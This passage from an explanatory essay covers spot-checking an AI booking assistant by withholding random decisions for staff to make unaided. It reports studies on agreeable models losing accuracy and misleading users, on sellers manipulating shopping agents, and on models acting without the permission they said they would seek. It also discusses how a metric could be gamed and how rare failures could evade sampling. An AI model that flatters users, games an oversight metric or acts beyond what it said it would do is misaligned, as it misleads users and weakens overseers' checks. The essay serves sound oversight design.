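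Naveed and Fain's study compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and an ordinary version had neither instruction. On neutral questions, all four were right 53–54% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly challenged their answers to another set of questions, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9%, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the most agreeable version on 8.7%. Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one version each. On average, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one.

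This does not prove that people prefer wrong answers, because participants rated discussions of opinion rather than the questions that measured accuracy. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as how readily it agreed, and participants rated the agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of their final emails.

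In real use, users' ratings don't always warn of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not their own or to actions against their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values. Some of these users had sent personal messages that the AI drafted, then immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

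If those users had written their messages unaided, comparing those messages with the AI's drafts might have revealed the mismatch. The comparison would work less well for false beliefs, because a person who has adopted one from an AI will also use it when deciding alone. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. When Sharma and colleagues used an ordinary preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit such behaviour, the share of harmful answers did not change substantially.

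### Sellers who influence the assistant

Sellers can also exploit a preference model, and experiments suggest that shopping agents are easy to influence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a study called ABxLab in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts strongly and predictably shifted agents' choices. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), altered product images led AI assistants to recommend inferior products.

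A seller can't tell which bookings the software will withhold, so it can't behave better on those. The check exposes manipulation that works on the assistant but not on people. If an altered photograph sways the assistant but looks ordinary to the employee, their choices will differ. But if a listing misleads both about its refund terms, they may choose the same hotel, and the check would miss the manipulation.

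Manipulation that affects few decisions may also go unnoticed. Suppose a hotel has found a way to win the assistant's bookings in a city that accounts for 2% of the organisation's hotel bookings, or two a day. The draw withholds about one of these every ten working days. Even if the employee disagrees every time, the disagreement rate for hotels rises by less than two percentage points, and each disagreement looks like an ordinary slip.

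Counting by seller is more sensitive. If a chain wins 30% of the assistant's committed choices but only 12% of the staff's unaided ones, 100 withheld hotel bookings, or 20 working days' worth, are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The chain may have an innocent advantage, such as a discount that only the assistant knows about. The organisation can investigate without using staff time by adapting an experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). The researchers showed an AI buyer the same eight products 200 times in shuffled order and recorded how often it bought each. They then had a second AI rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, to test whether its share of purchases would rise. The organisation could instead replace the chain's description with plain wording and see whether its share falls.

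### Conditions for resisting gaming

The assistant can't save its best work for the cases that people check if it has to commit to a choice before an unpredictable draw selects those cases. The committed choice also has to be the action itself, which the software stops just before it takes effect. Asking the assistant what it would do is not enough. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up a folder. In each scenario, the model saw a proposed action and could take it, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 of them, the models also had to do the task themselves with simulated tools, without seeing the proposed action.

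All ten models stopped to ask less often when they acted than when they judged. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but put a question to the user in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. The experiment does not explain the gap, because the two settings differed in several ways, including the format of the answer and whether the prompt mentioned permission. It is also not evidence that the models were deliberately gaming the test. But it shows that a model's judgment about an action can be a poor guide to what it will do. If an assistant says it would check with an employee before making a non-refundable booking, but then books without asking, a log of its statements would make it look more cautious than it is.

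Models did much better with explicit rules. The three that Pochampally tested on written policies reached 97.3–100% accuracy, so an organisation can probably narrow the gap by stating when the assistant has to ask.

Comparing actions requires tolerating minor differences. A rule that required every detail of a tool call to match the proposed action accepted only 59% of the calls it could score, but two human reviewers checked a sample and estimated that 94–96% of calls did what was intended. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences. An organisation that used such a strict rule would record many disagreements unrelated to preferences.

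Developers also have to keep the results that feed the alarm out of training. If they reward the assistant for a low disagreement rate, the rate becomes another score it can exploit. The rate can also become misleadingly low without any training. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of the assistant, each on 100 withheld decisions, and releases the one with the fewest disagreements. If every version has a true disagreement rate of 14%, the released version will show only about eight disagreements, by chance. Gao and colleagues studied the same kind of selection, but with the proxy in place of the check.

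An organisation that also wants to train on withheld decisions, as Christiano proposed, can randomly assign half of them to training and keep the other half for the alarm. At the same withholding rate, the alarm would then take six working days instead of three to detect that the model's error had tripled.

### Errors too rare to sample

If staff find no seriously bad choice in 300 withheld decisions, the organisation may feel reassured. But if 1% of the assistant's choices were bad, the chance of seeing none would still be

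0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%. A clean record of 300 therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, which at 2,000 decisions a day could still mean nearly 20 bad choices a day.

With a withholding rate of b, the average number of decisions before the draw selects a bad case is 1 / (b × the share of cases that are bad). If one decision in 1,000 is bad and b is 5%, the average is 1 / (0.05 × 0.001) = 20,000 decisions, or ten working days. There is a 37% chance of a longer wait, and it takes about 60,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad case.

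| Share of decisions that are bad | Average decisions until the draw selects one | Working days | Bad decisions already carried out, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 19 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 19 |

The last column is the same in every row because the draw selects one bad case in 20, however rare bad cases are. Nineteen overpriced taxis are a nuisance, but 19 emails that send personnel files to the wrong person are a serious breach of privacy. Staff also have to recognise the bad case when the draw selects it. They record about 140 disagreements in ten working days, and only one may be serious, so someone should individually review those that could do the most harm.

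In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a more worrying possibility. A system with goals of its own might fail at random, so rarely that it would probably never fail in training but would at some point in much wider use. It would not need to know which cases people were checking. If it failed once in 10,000 decisions, it would have a 97% chance of getting through 300 withheld decisions without a failure.

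### Low stakes and single disasters

Whether this limit is acceptable depends on how much harm one decision can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average over a long period then matters, and the period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

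ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data, and T is the total number of decisions. Four times as many decisions allow only twice the total loss, so the average loss per decision halves. Christiano argues that if people can score decisions correctly, continued retraining should achieve this. The system may do badly when conditions change, but it adapts before the losses add up. For neural networks, this is an informed expectation and not a proof.

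The bound means little when ρ is large. Suppose the assistant makes 100 wrong choices a day that cost $20 each, or $500,000 over 250 working days. Withheld decisions can reveal a rise in that figure, and retraining can reverse it. But if the assistant can also sign a $500,000 lease, one mistake could cost as much as a year of small ones. The draw would probably leave that decision to the assistant, and discovering the mistake afterwards would not cancel the lease.

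Random withholding therefore can't make a situation low-stakes. The organisation has to do that in other ways, such as capping what the assistant can spend, holding its emails for ten minutes before sending them, or requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible. Approval is a weaker test of a choice than an unaided decision, but it is a better safeguard against a single irreversible act because it applies every time rather than one time in 20.

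### Harms that an unaided person cannot recognise

Low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous if people can't tell good ones from bad ones. Christiano warns that things could then get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Filan gives the example of a company that makes a robot its chief executive and wants to reward it for decisions that increase long-run profit. The people in charge could not make those decisions as well themselves and could not be sure which of the robot's decisions were good.

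The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in an office, where an employee choosing between two software suppliers may not know which one will raise its prices in three years. The employee and the assistant may both be wrong even when they agree, and neither choice is a reliable standard for judging the other when they disagree.

Some harms are noticeable only in total. Suppose the assistant consistently picks hotels that cost $2 more than the ones staff would choose, with no benefit to anyone. No employee would object to $2, but over a year it adds up to nearly $50,000. The organisation can look for the gap in the log by comparing the average price of the committed choices with that of the unaided ones, but somebody would have to think of doing so. Even then, if the difference in price typically varies by $40 from one booking to the next, the $2 gap would be less than two standard errors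 from zero over the year's 1,250 withheld hotel bookings.

Other harms don't show up in the log. If a hotel sells its guests' personal data, staff can't tell from the listing or from a pleasant stay. They and the assistant may both keep choosing that hotel for years, and the disagreement rate will stay at 14%.
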